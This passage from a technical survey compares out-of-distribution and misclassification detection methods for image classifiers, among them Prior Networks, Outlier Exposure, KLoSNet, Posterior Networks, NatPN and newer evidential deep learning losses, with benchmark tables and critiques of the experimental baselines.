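| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

The reverse Prior Network beat the ensemble in five of six tests. Mutual information may not have been the ensemble's best score. In Nandy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an ensemble did about half a point to a point better with top probability than with mutual information. That difference is too small to close most of the gaps in those five tests.

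In the sixth test, the Prior Network could barely separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 57.8, even though its score against LSUN was perfect. The ensemble, which was never trained on outliers, reached 76.5. Malinin and Gales attributed the Prior Network's poor result to both the classifier, which was wrong on 28% of CIFAR-100 images, and the training outliers. They suggested that a dataset with better contrast would help. Learning to treat TinyImageNet pictures as unfamiliar evidently did not teach the network to treat CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles the same way.

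The 2019 comparison reports classification error but not how well each method detects its misclassifications, so it doesn't show whether a Prior Network does this better than an ensemble.

### Adversarial images as outliers

Malinin and Gales also replaced the outliers with adversarial versions of the training images. The target for these images was a Dirichlet with parameters of 2 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, which is wide but still favours the correct class. The network therefore learned to classify attacked images correctly while being uncertain about them.

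They generated the training attacks with the one-step Fast Gradient Sign method and tested against a stronger attack that takes up to 1,000 steps with full access to the network. The attacker tries to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes. This changes the predicted class but not the top probability or the entropy, so a detector that relies on those values cannot distinguish the attacked input from the original.

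Malinin and Gales measured the joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the prediction and escape detection. They set the detection threshold so that this rate equals the share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly flags. A rate of 0.5 means the detector is useless. On CIFAR-10 after 1,000 steps, the rate was 0.25 for the Prior Network and 0.5 for every baseline: an ordinary network, a network trained to classify attacked images, and dropout versions of both. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

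This comparison is fairer than the OOD one in one respect, because some of the baselines had also trained on attacked images. But those baselines had learned only to classify such images, while the Prior Network had also learned to flag them. The main attack was also designed to preserve the class probabilities but not the Dirichlet strength, on which the Prior Network's mutual information score depends. Malinin and Gales tried an attack on the whole Dirichlet, but found it harder to optimize and less effective. Their main tests used only attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. Kopetzki and colleagues later tested Dirichlet-based methods against a broader set of attacks.

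### Ambiguous images that resemble outliers

Nandy and colleagues argued that reversing the KL divergence had not fully solved the problem of ambiguous images. They compared two Dirichlets with the same strength, S = 102. Mutual information is 0.0008 for a confident prediction, (0.01, 0.01, 101.98), and 0.0097 for an ambiguous one, (34, 34, 34). Differential entropy rises from −199.1 to −3.45. Ambiguity therefore moves both scores towards the values for outliers, even when S stays the same.

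Trained networks worsen the problem because they also tend to give misclassified images a lower S. An image that could be a cat or a dog therefore gets a fairly flat Dirichlet, and training on outliers makes the network give unfamiliar images a flat Dirichlet too.

To fix this, Nandy and colleagues moved the outliers' target further away by training the network to give outliers parameters below 1. These parameters produce the same inside-out shape that the forward KL divergence had produced by accident for ambiguous images. Mutual information is 0.03 for (10, 10, 10), which could represent an ambiguous familiar image, 0.10 for a fairly flat (3, 3, 3), and 0.84 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

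To get there, they dropped the KL targets and added one term to each half of an ordinary classification loss:

L_in = −ln p_y − (λ_in/K) Σ_k σ(z_k)

L_out = −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k − (λ_out/K) Σ_k σ(z_k)

Here z_k and p_k are the inputs and outputs of the softmax, y is the correct class, and α_k = exp(z_k). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) stays between 0 and 1, so the added term cannot dominate the rest of the loss. Training minimizes the average of L_in over the labelled images plus half the average of L_out over the outliers.

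Shifting all the z values together changes S but not the probabilities, so the added terms can control S separately. A positive λ_in pushes the z values up for familiar images, while a negative λ_out pushes them below zero for outliers, which makes the α values drop below 1.

### Softmax networks given the same outliers

If both λ values are zero, the loss reduces to Outlier Exposure, a method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that trains an ordinary softmax network to give every class equal probability on outliers. Nandy and colleagues compared it with Prior Networks using the same type of network and the same outliers, a comparison missing from the 2018 and 2019 papers.

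The outliers were CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 networks, CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-100 networks, and 25,000 random ImageNet images for the TinyImageNet networks. The table gives AUROC in percent, computed from the best available score for the ensemble and the 2019 Prior Network, top probability for the two softmax columns, and mutual information for Nandy and colleagues' network.

| Trained on | OOD test set | Softmax | Ensemble | Outlier Exposure | 2019 Prior Network | Nandy and colleagues |
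|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 90.3 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 68.8 | 69.6 | 89.5 | 83.8 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 72.5 | 73.4 | 92.2 | 89.3 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 91.3 | 85.6 | 99.9 |
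| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 89.5 | 85.0 | 99.6 |
| TinyImageNet | Textures | 70.9 | 76.2 | 95.8 | 92.6 | 98.7 |

On CIFAR-10, training with outliers accounts for nearly all of the Prior Network's advantage. It raised the softmax network's score against TinyImageNet from 88.9 to 98.2, slightly above the 2019 Prior Network. On the two larger problems, the softmax network trained with outliers beat the 2019 Prior Network in every comparison, by about 2 to 6 points. Nandy and colleagues trained that Prior Network themselves. Their CIFAR-10 version scored higher than Malinin and Gales had reported, so there is no sign there of a weak reproduction that could have favoured their own method.

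Nandy and colleagues' own network beat Outlier Exposure in all nine tests, and the Dirichlet strength did contribute on CIFAR-100. With TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar data, scoring inputs by the network's top probability gave 89.2, about the same as Outlier Exposure, while scoring them by its mutual information gave 94.5. This is better evidence for the value of a Dirichlet than any 2018 or 2019 result, because both networks trained on the same outliers.

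The inside-out shape improved detection less than one would expect from the argument for it. In a CIFAR-100 experiment, Nandy and colleagues kept the term that sharpens the Dirichlet on familiar images but set λ_out to zero. Mutual information still scored 93.6 against TinyImageNet, so pushing the outliers' parameters below 1 added only 0.9 points. It also made differential entropy, which Malinin and Gales had recommended for OOD detection, generally lower on outliers than on familiar images. Treating higher values as a sign of unfamiliar data, as is usual, gave an AUROC of 6.0 for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet.

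Results also depended on how closely the outliers resembled the test images. Nandy and colleagues trained a network with just two outputs, one for CIFAR-10 images and one for the CIFAR-100 outliers. Although it was not trained to tell the CIFAR-10 classes apart, it matched their Prior Network at detecting TinyImageNet images (99.0 for both) and beat it on STL-10 (93.7 compared with 85.3). Nine of STL-10's ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10, so the two-output network was probably recognizing the style of a dataset more than unfamiliar objects. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers, the same approach scored well below the Prior Network on TinyImageNet (84.8 compared with 94.5).

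The TinyImageNet networks had a different problem. TinyImageNet is part of ImageNet, so a random draw of ImageNet pictures could include classes that the networks were learning to recognize.

The Dirichlet-based methods had no advantage in detecting misclassifications. With top probability as the uncertainty measure, the ordinary softmax network had an AUROC of 93.3 on CIFAR-10 and 86.8 on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.6 and 79.3 for the 2019 Prior Network and 92.6 and 86.4 for Nandy and colleagues' network. Dropout and the ensemble did slightly better than plain softmax on both datasets. Mutual information detected errors less well than top probability, with AUROCs of 89.9 and 82.3 for Nandy and colleagues' network.

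### One score for errors and unfamiliar images

A person using a classifier may not care whether a prediction is unreliable because the image is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. Corbière, Lafon and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond First-Order Uncertainty Estimation with Evidential Models for Open-World Recognition*, proposed a single score for both cases, called KLoS:

KLoS(x) = KL[Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(γ_ŷ)]

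Here γ_ŷ is a sharp Dirichlet on the predicted class ŷ. In the experiments, its parameters are 101 for that class and 1 for each of the others. The quantity is the same as the reverse objective's term for labelled images, but with the predicted class in place of the true one. It is low only if the output is close to what the network learned to give for a typical image of that class.

The score rises when classes are ambiguous, when there is too little evidence, and when there is too much. The last case matters because S does not always fall on unfamiliar inputs. In a test on artificial points, Corbière and colleagues found that mutual information decreased with distance from the training data, because their simple classifier produced larger parameters far from the class boundaries.

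If the main classifier picks the wrong class, KLoS compares its output with the wrong target. Corbière and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network, KLoSNet, to predict what the score would be with the true class. KLoSNet takes the main classifier's internal features as input and trains on the same labelled images.

Their main experiments used no outliers. The combined task was to separate correct predictions from a mixture of misclassified and OOD images. They repeated the misclassified images so that both kinds of failure counted equally. The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet as the OOD set. The Mahalanobis method, by Lee and colleagues, measures how far an image's features are from those typical of each class.

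| Score | Errors | OOD | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 87.6 | 80.3 | 85.2 |
| Mutual information | 84.1 | 80.6 | 83.4 |
| Differential entropy | 86.8 | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.2 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| KLoSNet | 92.5 | 86.6 | 91.2 |

KLoSNet performed best on the combined task. Most of the improvement came from the KLoS formula, which scored 90.4 without the additional network. On CIFAR-100, KLoSNet and Mahalanobis were closer, and Mahalanobis was better in some tests.

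All these scores came from the same evidential network, and the comparison didn't include an ordinary softmax network, dropout or an ensemble. The top probability looks weak here. Nandy and colleagues had reported 93.3 for errors and 88.9 for TinyImageNet from an ordinary softmax network of the same general design, which is higher than KLoSNet on both. Training details differed between the two studies, so this doesn't prove that softmax is better. Corbière and colleagues showed how to improve detection with an evidential network, but they didn't show that the result beats a standard classifier.

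### When suitable outliers are missing

Corbière and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks with the reverse objective and changed only the outliers. They tested each network on TinyImageNet, using mutual information:

| Outliers used in training | AUROC against TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.6 |
| LSUN | 82.9 |
| None | 80.6 |
| SVHN | 78.5 |

Outliers from CIFAR-100, which were used by Malinin and Gales and by Nandy and colleagues, improved detection by 12 points. LSUN scenes improved it by about 2 points, and house numbers made it slightly worse than training without outliers. This is probably because house numbers look so different from CIFAR-10 photographs that the network can separate the two by crude features, which don't help it detect pictures of other everyday objects.

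Researchers disagree about how to handle this dependence. Nandy and colleagues argued that a real dataset is more practical than artificial outliers and performs better, and they stressed that they did not use their test datasets in training. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, objected that a suitable dataset may be unavailable or costly to collect in some applications. Malinin and Gales had themselves warned in 2019 that an inappropriate choice can limit detection on complex datasets.

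KLoS was less sensitive to the choice of outliers. With no outliers in training, it scored 85.4 against TinyImageNet. This was higher than mutual information scored with LSUN or SVHN as outliers, but 7 points lower than mutual information scored with CIFAR-100. Corbière and colleagues also plotted S for a network trained without outliers and found that unfamiliar images did not reliably have lower values than familiar ones.

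## Posterior Networks and evidence from density estimates, 2020 to 2023

*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) had already explained why the Dirichlet strength S can stay high for unfamiliar images. A Prior Network computes its Dirichlet parameters directly, and training controls them only for the labelled images and the supplied outliers, so they can take any value for other inputs. When Charpentier and colleagues trained a Prior Network on MNIST with random noise as the outliers, its confidence increased as inputs moved further from the digits.

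PostNet has a fixed amount of evidence to distribute, so assigning more to one region leaves less for the rest. It needs no outliers for training. In the 2020 experiments, it usually detected unfamiliar images better than the Prior Networks it was compared with, but an ensemble of ten ordinary networks outperformed PostNet on every image test that used normal pixel values.

### A fixed budget of evidence

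PostNet first uses an encoder network to compress the image into a short list of numbers, z (six by default). For each class c, it then estimates the density p(z | c), which is high where that class's training images cluster and low elsewhere.

A normalizing flow provides this estimate. It learns a reversible transformation g between the features and a simple bell-shaped distribution with density p₀:

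p(z) = p₀(g(z)) · |det ∂g/∂z|

The determinant measures how much g stretches or squeezes the space around z. Including it keeps the total probability at 1. PostNet multiplies each class's density by N_c, the number of training images in that class, and adds a prior count of 1:

α_c = 1 + N_c · p(z | c)

Suppose each of ten classes has 5,000 training images. If the density at z is 0.01 for trucks and almost zero for the other classes, the evidence for truck is 50, the vacuity is 10/60 = 0.17, and truck has a mean probability of 51/60 = 0.85. If the density is 0.000001 for every class, each class has evidence of 0.005 and a mean probability of 0.1, and the vacuity is 0.995.

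The encoder and the flows train together on the loss

L = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) − λh

where y is the correct class, h is the differential entropy and λ is 0.00001. The first two terms are the expected cross-entropy, which falls as evidence for the correct class grows. The last term slightly favours flatter Dirichlets. Because each density must integrate to 1, raising it around the training images lowers it elsewhere, and PostNet can learn to withhold evidence without seeing any outliers.

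The budget limits evidence across the feature space, but not across all possible images. If the encoder gives a house number the same features as a truck, both receive the same evidence. PostNet therefore depends on an encoder that gives unfamiliar images different features from familiar ones, which neither the loss nor the budget guarantees.

### Classes left out of tabular data

PostNet's largest gains were on tabular data. The Sensorless Drive dataset contains measurements of motor currents in 11 classes, and Charpentier and colleagues removed two classes from training to serve as the OOD data. They measured detection by AUPR with the familiar data as the positive class, so chance is roughly 50 if they tested on every example from the removed classes. PostNet scored 88.7, compared with 50.6 for the ensemble, 40.6 for dropout and 38.1 for a reverse Prior Network with noise as its outliers.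 On Segment, a smaller dataset with one class removed, PostNet scored 98.1 and the ensemble 58.1. Both comparisons use S for the Dirichlet-based methods and the variance of the predicted class's probability for the ensemble and dropout.

Part of this gap may come from the scale of the inputs. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled every column to between 0 and 1 using only the training data, so an example from a removed class could fall outside that range. They suggest this may be why tabular data was harder than images for the other methods.

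The PostNet paper also tested the model with its components removed one at a time. On Segment, replacing the flows with direct outputs lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 93.1%, but the OOD score based on S fell from 98.1 to 35.5. Most of PostNet's advantage on Segment therefore comes from the density estimate rather than better classification. Training the flows on top of a frozen encoder gave 99.9 on Segment but only 71.8 on Sensorless Drive, so joint training did not help in every case.

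Later methods use the same approach. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, combine the counts from several PostNets into a set of possible predictions. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also starts from the posterior-network formula.

### Digits and photographs

On MNIST, every method classified about 99% of the digits correctly. When the unfamiliar inputs came from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the best AUPR scores were 97.1 for the ensemble, 95.8 for PostNet and 94.0 for dropout. The forward Prior Network reached 93.4 with random noise as its outliers, and the reverse version only 60.8. With Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar inputs, the forward Prior Network scored 98.4, slightly above the ensemble at 98.2 and PostNet at 97.8.

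The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The correct-predictions column shows the AUPR for separating correct predictions (the positive class) from errors by top probability. The OOD columns show the AUPR for separating CIFAR-10 (the positive class) from SVHN, using either top probability or the measure of epistemic uncertainty (S or variance). Chance is about 32 for the small network and 28 for VGG16, a larger standard image network that was also trained on more data.

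| Network and method | Accuracy (%) | Correct predictions | OOD, top probability | OOD, S or variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: dropout | 71.7 | 92.2 | 72.9 | 41.7 |
| Small: ensemble | 81.2 | 96.6 | 77.8 | 55.2 |
| Small: reverse Prior Network, noise outliers | 62.9 | 85.6 | 67.1 | 56.6 |
| Small: PostNet | 76.5 | 94.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| VGG16: ensemble | 91.3 | 99.1 | 80.1 | 75.1 |
| VGG16: reverse Prior Network, CIFAR-100 outliers | 88.2 | 95.4 | 56.7 | 73.4 |
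| VGG16: PostNet | 90.1 | 98.9 | 76.0 | 75.6 |

PostNet is the best method in both groups if only epistemic scores are compared. But an ensemble can also be scored by its top probability, and with that score it beats PostNet by 4 to 5 points. Dropout also matches PostNet on the small network. The 2020 paper's main CIFAR-10 comparison omits the ensemble, which appears only in the supplementary results, and neither includes an ordinary softmax network.

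PostNet's own top probability detected house numbers at least as well as S did. In a further test with four encoders, the top probability was better with all four, by 2.5 to 14.5 points. The density estimate may still have helped, because the top probability also depends on it. When evidence is scarce, the prior counts of 1 pull the class probabilities towards equality.

The Prior Networks were weak baselines. With VGG16 and trained with noise as the outliers, the forward version classified only 27% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly and the reverse version 65%. Malinin and Gales had reached 85% and 92.5% with outliers from CIFAR-100. Even when Charpentier and colleagues used CIFAR-100, their reverse Prior Network had an AUPR of only 73.4 against SVHN. Malinin and Gales had reported an AUROC of 98.2 for that pair of datasets, which would normally go with a much higher AUPR. The comparison shows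 that PostNet works better when suitable outliers are unavailable, but not that it beats a Prior Network trained well with them.

The ensemble scored higher than PostNet on misclassification detection with both networks. It was also more accurate, which by itself raises this AUPR, so these results can't show which method ranks errors better. They provide no evidence of an advantage for PostNet.

### Images on the wrong numerical scale

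Image classifiers usually receive pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. Charpentier and colleagues added a test that skips this rescaling for the OOD images, so those images have values up to 255 instead of 1. They call such data out-of-domain, or OODom.

With the small CIFAR-10 network, PostNet detected wrong-scale house numbers with an AUPR of 100. The ensemble's better score was 90.0, and dropout's was 47.1. The reverse Prior Network scored 17.8, about the lowest AUPR possible with test sets of these sizes, because it was more confident about almost every wrong-scale house number than about the CIFAR-10 photographs. With VGG16, PostNet's score fell to 92.1 and the ensemble's fell to 24.4.

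Ordinary outputs fail on very large inputs because of the extrapolation problem that Gal and Ghahramani described. In PostNet, these inputs instead move the features far from the training data, where the density is close to zero.

This is an extreme form of far OOD, and a single line of code that checks for pixel values above 1 would catch nearly all of these images. The test exposes a real fault in the other methods, but PostNet's success is little evidence that it can detect an unfamiliar animal in a correctly scaled photograph.

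### One density for all classes

PostNet needs a separate flow for each class, so its cost grows with the number of classes. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replaced these with a single flow. A simple output layer predicts the class probabilities χ_k, and the flow determines the total evidence n:

n = N_H · p(z)

α_k = 1 + n · χ_k

The same approach also works for predicting quantities and counts, which PostNet could not do.

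The evidence budget, N_H, no longer has to equal the number of training images, so the evidence is on an adjustable scale and is not a literal count of similar examples. Density values shrink rapidly as the number of features grows, so the team made the budget grow exponentially with that number. With 16 features, one of the settings they tried, the budget is e^16, or about 9 million, although CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

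Charpentier and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, multiplying almost any input by ever larger numbers brings its evidence toward zero. This fits the near-perfect results on wrongly scaled inputs, but the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary OOD images, whose pixel values stay within the normal range.

The 2021 experiments compared single networks with ensembles of five, including an ensemble of five Natural Posterior Networks (NatPNs). This ensemble adds up its members' evidence:

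α_k = 1 + Σ_m n_m · χ_mk

where m runs over the members. If every member finds the input unfamiliar, the total stays close to zero. But a single overconfident member can outweigh the others: evidence of 1,000 from one and 1 from each of the other four still produces a confident prediction.

The table shows each method's AUPR for OOD detection, with familiar data as the positive class, using the better of two scores. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

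| Trained on | OOD test set | Dropout | Ensemble | PostNet | NatPN | NatPN ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | KMNIST | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 75.9 | 90.8 | 92.1 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 92.5 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 80.6 | 85.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
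| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 71.8 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 82.1 |
| Sensorless Drive | Two removed classes | 32.6 | 32.6 | 92.6 | 81.4 | 83.7 |

A single NatPN beat the ordinary ensemble in six of the seven tests, though by less than a point on CelebA, and lost by 3 points on SVHN. It processed a batch of CIFAR-10 images in 76 milliseconds, about a fifth of the ensemble's 362. On the clothing images, it did much better than an ordinary softmax network, which scored 71.8 against MNIST and 82.3 against KMNIST.

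The ensemble of NatPNs beat the ordinary ensemble in all seven tests, by margins ranging from almost zero on SVHN to about 6 points on CelebA. Both ensembles have five members and took about the same time, so the comparison is fair in terms of computation. The result suggests that density-based evidence and ensembling can complement each other. However, the combination loses the speed of a single pass, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower (89.2% compared with 90.0%).

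None of the image tests used near-OOD data. The NatPN team left out CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet because both contain animals and vehicles similar to those in CIFAR-10, and they questioned whether such images count as OOD. Their definition is defensible, but it excludes the hardest standard tests. They acknowledged that NatPN might not capture OOD data close to the training data.

### Confidence on corrupted photographs

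To test dataset shift, both teams used CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. They plotted accuracy and the average Dirichlet strength at each level. The 2020 experiment compared the average strength at each level with the average at the mildest level, and the 2021 experiment compared it with the average on clean images.

PostNet and NatPN appropriately became more uncertain as the corruptions grew more severe. Their S fell more steeply than that of the methods they were compared with, while their accuracy remained competitive. In the 2020 comparison, the other methods stayed about as confident even as they made more mistakes.

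The abstract of the 2020 paper claims state-of-the-art calibration under dataset shift, but the plots show a relative change in S, which doesn't measure calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. The same relative change in evidence can affect the predicted probability very differently. If the evidence for one of ten classes falls from 10,000 to 5,000, the class's mean probability barely changes, from 0.999 to 0.998. If the evidence falls from 20 to 10, the probability drops from 0.70 to 0.55.

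Neither paper reports a calibration score for the corrupted images. For clean images, both report the Brier score, which measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (lower is better). In the 2020 paper, PostNet with VGG16 scored 15.4 and the ensemble 17.7. The ensemble scored 17.3 in the 2021 paper, better than PostNet at 20.2 and NatPN at 20.0. So PostNet did not consistently beat ensembles even on clean images, and the corruption experiments don't show whether its probabilities still matched its accuracy. Kopetzki and colleagues later tested PostNet under deliberate perturbations.

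### How much the design choices matter

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warned that methods using a single network can be very sensitive to its architecture, training procedure and data. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, studied this sensitivity in NatPN and in DUE, which instead uses a Gaussian process on top of the encoder.

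Most of their experiments used models trained on CIFAR-100 and averaged OOD detection results over five datasets. One of the five was the wrong-scale version of SVHN, so the averages include a test that favours density-based methods.

Across six ways of training NatPN, its accuracy stayed between 71% and 72%, but the OOD score based on evidence ranged from 52 to 69. The score based on overall predictive uncertainty was higher, at 74 to 75. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how useful their density estimates are. Training the encoder and the uncertainty component together generally worked better than freezing the encoder, as did giving them separate learning rates.

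Pretraining also had a large effect. With a larger encoder, the OOD score based on evidence was 85.8 without pretraining, 76.9 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself, and 89.1 after pretraining on ImageNet. More varied data evidently helped the encoder produce features that separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Newer and larger architectures also raised the score, from 81.8 with ResNet18, a small standard network, to 90.2 with Swin, a more recent design.

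Charpentier and colleagues varied the number of prior counts and the weight of the entropy term in NatPN's loss, and found that performance changed little in most cases. However, pushing predictions too strongly towards equal probabilities reduced performance, especially on data with few labelling errors.

They also examined feature collapse, in which the encoder discards information it doesn't need to tell the classes apart. The 2021 paper had already given the example of a network that classifies shapes and so may ignore colour. NatPN would then probably miss a change in colour, however good its density estimate was.

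One remedy is to make the encoder preserve distances between images, so that different images keep different features. This reduced the collapse and improved OOD detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of medical images. Training the network to reconstruct the original image from its features did not prevent the collapse.

Preserving more information, in this case colour, also made a network trained on ordinary MNIST digits worse at classifying coloured digits. Ignoring colour helps a classifier recognize a familiar digit in a new colour, but it also prevents the density estimate from reflecting that the colour is new.

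## Newer evidential losses on a shared test with near and far images, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several groups have returned to EDL's simpler design, in which the network outputs evidence directly, and changed its loss or the way it turns evidence into a Dirichlet. They test their versions in nearly the same way, so their results can be compared in one table. The best OOD scores are 11 to 13 points above plain EDL for images of house numbers, but only about 4 points above for CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data. The table includes no deep ensemble, and several of the gains are no larger than the variation between training runs.

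### The shared test

Researchers train a network on MNIST or CIFAR-10 without any outliers, then report its accuracy, an AUPR for separating correct predictions from errors, and an AUPR for separating familiar from unfamiliar images. Correct predictions and familiar images are the positive classes. For MNIST, the unfamiliar images are KMNIST characters and Fashion-MNIST clothing. For CIFAR-10, they are SVHN house numbers (far OOD) and CIFAR-100 photographs (near OOD). Most methods get two OOD scores, one from the top probability and one from vacuity.

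*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, a preprint from May 2026, has the widest comparison of this kind. It introduces a method called GEDL, whose CIFAR-10 results come from VGG16 networks trained five times with different random seeds. For the other methods in the main table, the GEDL team took figures from the original papers or evaluated networks that other researchers released. An extended table adds three methods but reports no spread for them, so their figures are probably from single runs.

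Copying earlier results carries over any weak baselines. The accuracies of the two Prior Networks in the main table match those of the weak, noise-trained versions in Charpentier and colleagues' 2020 experiments.

The dropout baseline looks faulty too. Its AUPR against CIFAR-100 is 45.6, which is below the roughly 50 that random scores would get, because the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets are the same size. Dropout did far better than chance on the same pair of datasets in Malinin and Gales's 2018 experiments.

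On MNIST, plain EDL scores 97.0 against KMNIST and 98.1 against Fashion-MNIST in the GEDL comparison, almost the same as the scores of the ensemble that Charpentier and colleagues tested in 2020. The best newer methods reach 99.8 and 99.7. These scores leave so little room for improvement that CIFAR-10 is the more informative half of the test.

### What the variants changed

I-EDL, which Deng and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses Fisher information to reweight the parts of the loss. Fisher information measures how strongly a distribution responds to a small change in its parameters. The reweighting is meant to keep evidence from growing too large and to make the uncertainty estimates more stable.

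R-EDL, by Chen and colleagues, changes the counts that the Dirichlet starts with:

α_k = e_k + W/K

EDL sets the prior strength W equal to the number of classes K, which adds W/K = 1 to each class's evidence. R-EDL treats W as a setting to tune. If a ten-class network has evidence of 5 for one class and none for the others, that class has a mean probability of 6/15 = 0.40 with W = 10 and 5.2/7 = 0.74 with W = 2.

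Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, removed the added count. Their method, DAEDL, uses α_k = exp(z_k) during training, so the mean of the Dirichlet is the ordinary softmax output. They object that in a three-class problem, EDL turns evidence of (1, 0, 0) into a probability of only 0.5, even for a very typical image. An EDL supporter could reply that 0.5 is sensible for so little evidence, but Yoon and Kim are concerned that evidence has no fixed scale, so the network may not learn how much it needs to produce.

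DAEDL also brings back density estimation. After training, Yoon and Kim fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's features. Unlike PostNet's flows, these Gaussians need no training of their own. DAEDL rescales the log density of a new image to between 0 and 1 and combines it with the z values. When the density is very low, the class probabilities become equal. Yoon and Kim demonstrated the problem they wanted to solve on two crescent-shaped clusters of points, where EDL and softmax were uncertain mainly along the boundary between the clusters and confident about points far from both.

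In 2025 the same two researchers introduced flexible EDL (F-EDL), which replaces the Dirichlet with a broader family of distributions that can express more kinds of uncertainty.

The two methods from May 2026 both change the penalty on evidence. EDL penalizes only evidence for wrong classes, whereas GEDL penalizes evidence for every class:

L = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) + λ · KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(prior)]

With a flat prior, GEDL's loss would be PostNet's with a much heavier penalty, because the KL divergence from a flat Dirichlet equals the negative differential entropy plus a constant. The remaining difference is that PostNet gets its evidence from a density, while GEDL's network outputs it directly.

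GEDL also makes the prior strength W depend on the total evidence. In a ten-class problem, W is 10 when there is no evidence, 1.36 when the evidence is 1, and 0.59 when it is 10. As a result, S no longer always rises with evidence. It falls from 10 to 2.4, then rises to 10.6. The uncertainty mass, W/S, still falls steadily, from 1 to 0.58 to 0.06, so GEDL has to use W/S as its score.

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, also penalize evidence for every class, but keep EDL's squared error. Their method, VI-EDL, puts a ceiling on the evidence as well:

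e_k = softplus(γ · (cos(x, r_k) − m))

Here x is the image's feature vector, r_k is a learned prototype for class k, and softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. The cosine depends only on the feature vector's direction, so a vector can't produce more evidence just by being long. If the learned values were γ = 20 and m = 0.5, a perfect match would get evidence of 10, and a feature vector at right angles to the prototype would get almost none.

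These researchers disagree about the added count of 1. Tang and colleagues derived an upper bound on the model's average loss on unseen data and showed that it is lowest when the prior count is 1 for every class. But the bound rises with the counts, and their proof covers only counts of at least 1, so the minimum falls at 1 because of that restriction. The result does not rule out the smaller counts that R-EDL allows, and reducing the upper bound does not guarantee better predictions.

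### Training images with no evidence

Tang and colleagues wanted to prevent excessive evidence, whereas *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) studies training images that get too little. If all of an EDL network's outputs for an image are negative, ReLU sets the evidence to zero, and small changes to the network don't affect the loss. The network therefore learns nothing from that image, even though it is labeled.

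A network should output no evidence for an unfamiliar image, but if it does so for a training image, it can't learn from that image. Pandey and colleagues demonstrated this with four MNIST digits. A softmax network soon learned all four, but after 100 training steps an EDL network had learned only two (50% accuracy) and assigned no evidence to the others.

One remedy is to use an exponential in place of ReLU, because its slope gets small but never reaches zero. Pandey and colleagues also added a term to the loss:

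L_cor = −(K/S) · z_y if z_y < 0, and 0 otherwise

When an image has no evidence, K/S is 1 and the term raises the output for the correct class. This effect weakens as evidence accumulates. This extends RED, a method Pandey and Yu published in 2023.

The table shows accuracy in percent, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

| Dataset | ReLU | Exponential | Exponential with added term |
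|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5 ± 13.4 | 95.2 ± 0.1 | 95.4 ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5 ± 3.9 | 75.8 ± 0.4 | 76.0 ± 0.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 33.1 ± 0.9 | 90.0 ± 0.1 | 90.6 ± 0.1 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ReLU. The added term improved accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is within the variation between runs, and by a more convincing 0.6 points on TinyImageNet. The ReLU result on CIFAR-10 would occur if two of the three runs stayed at chance (10%) and the third reached 38.5%.

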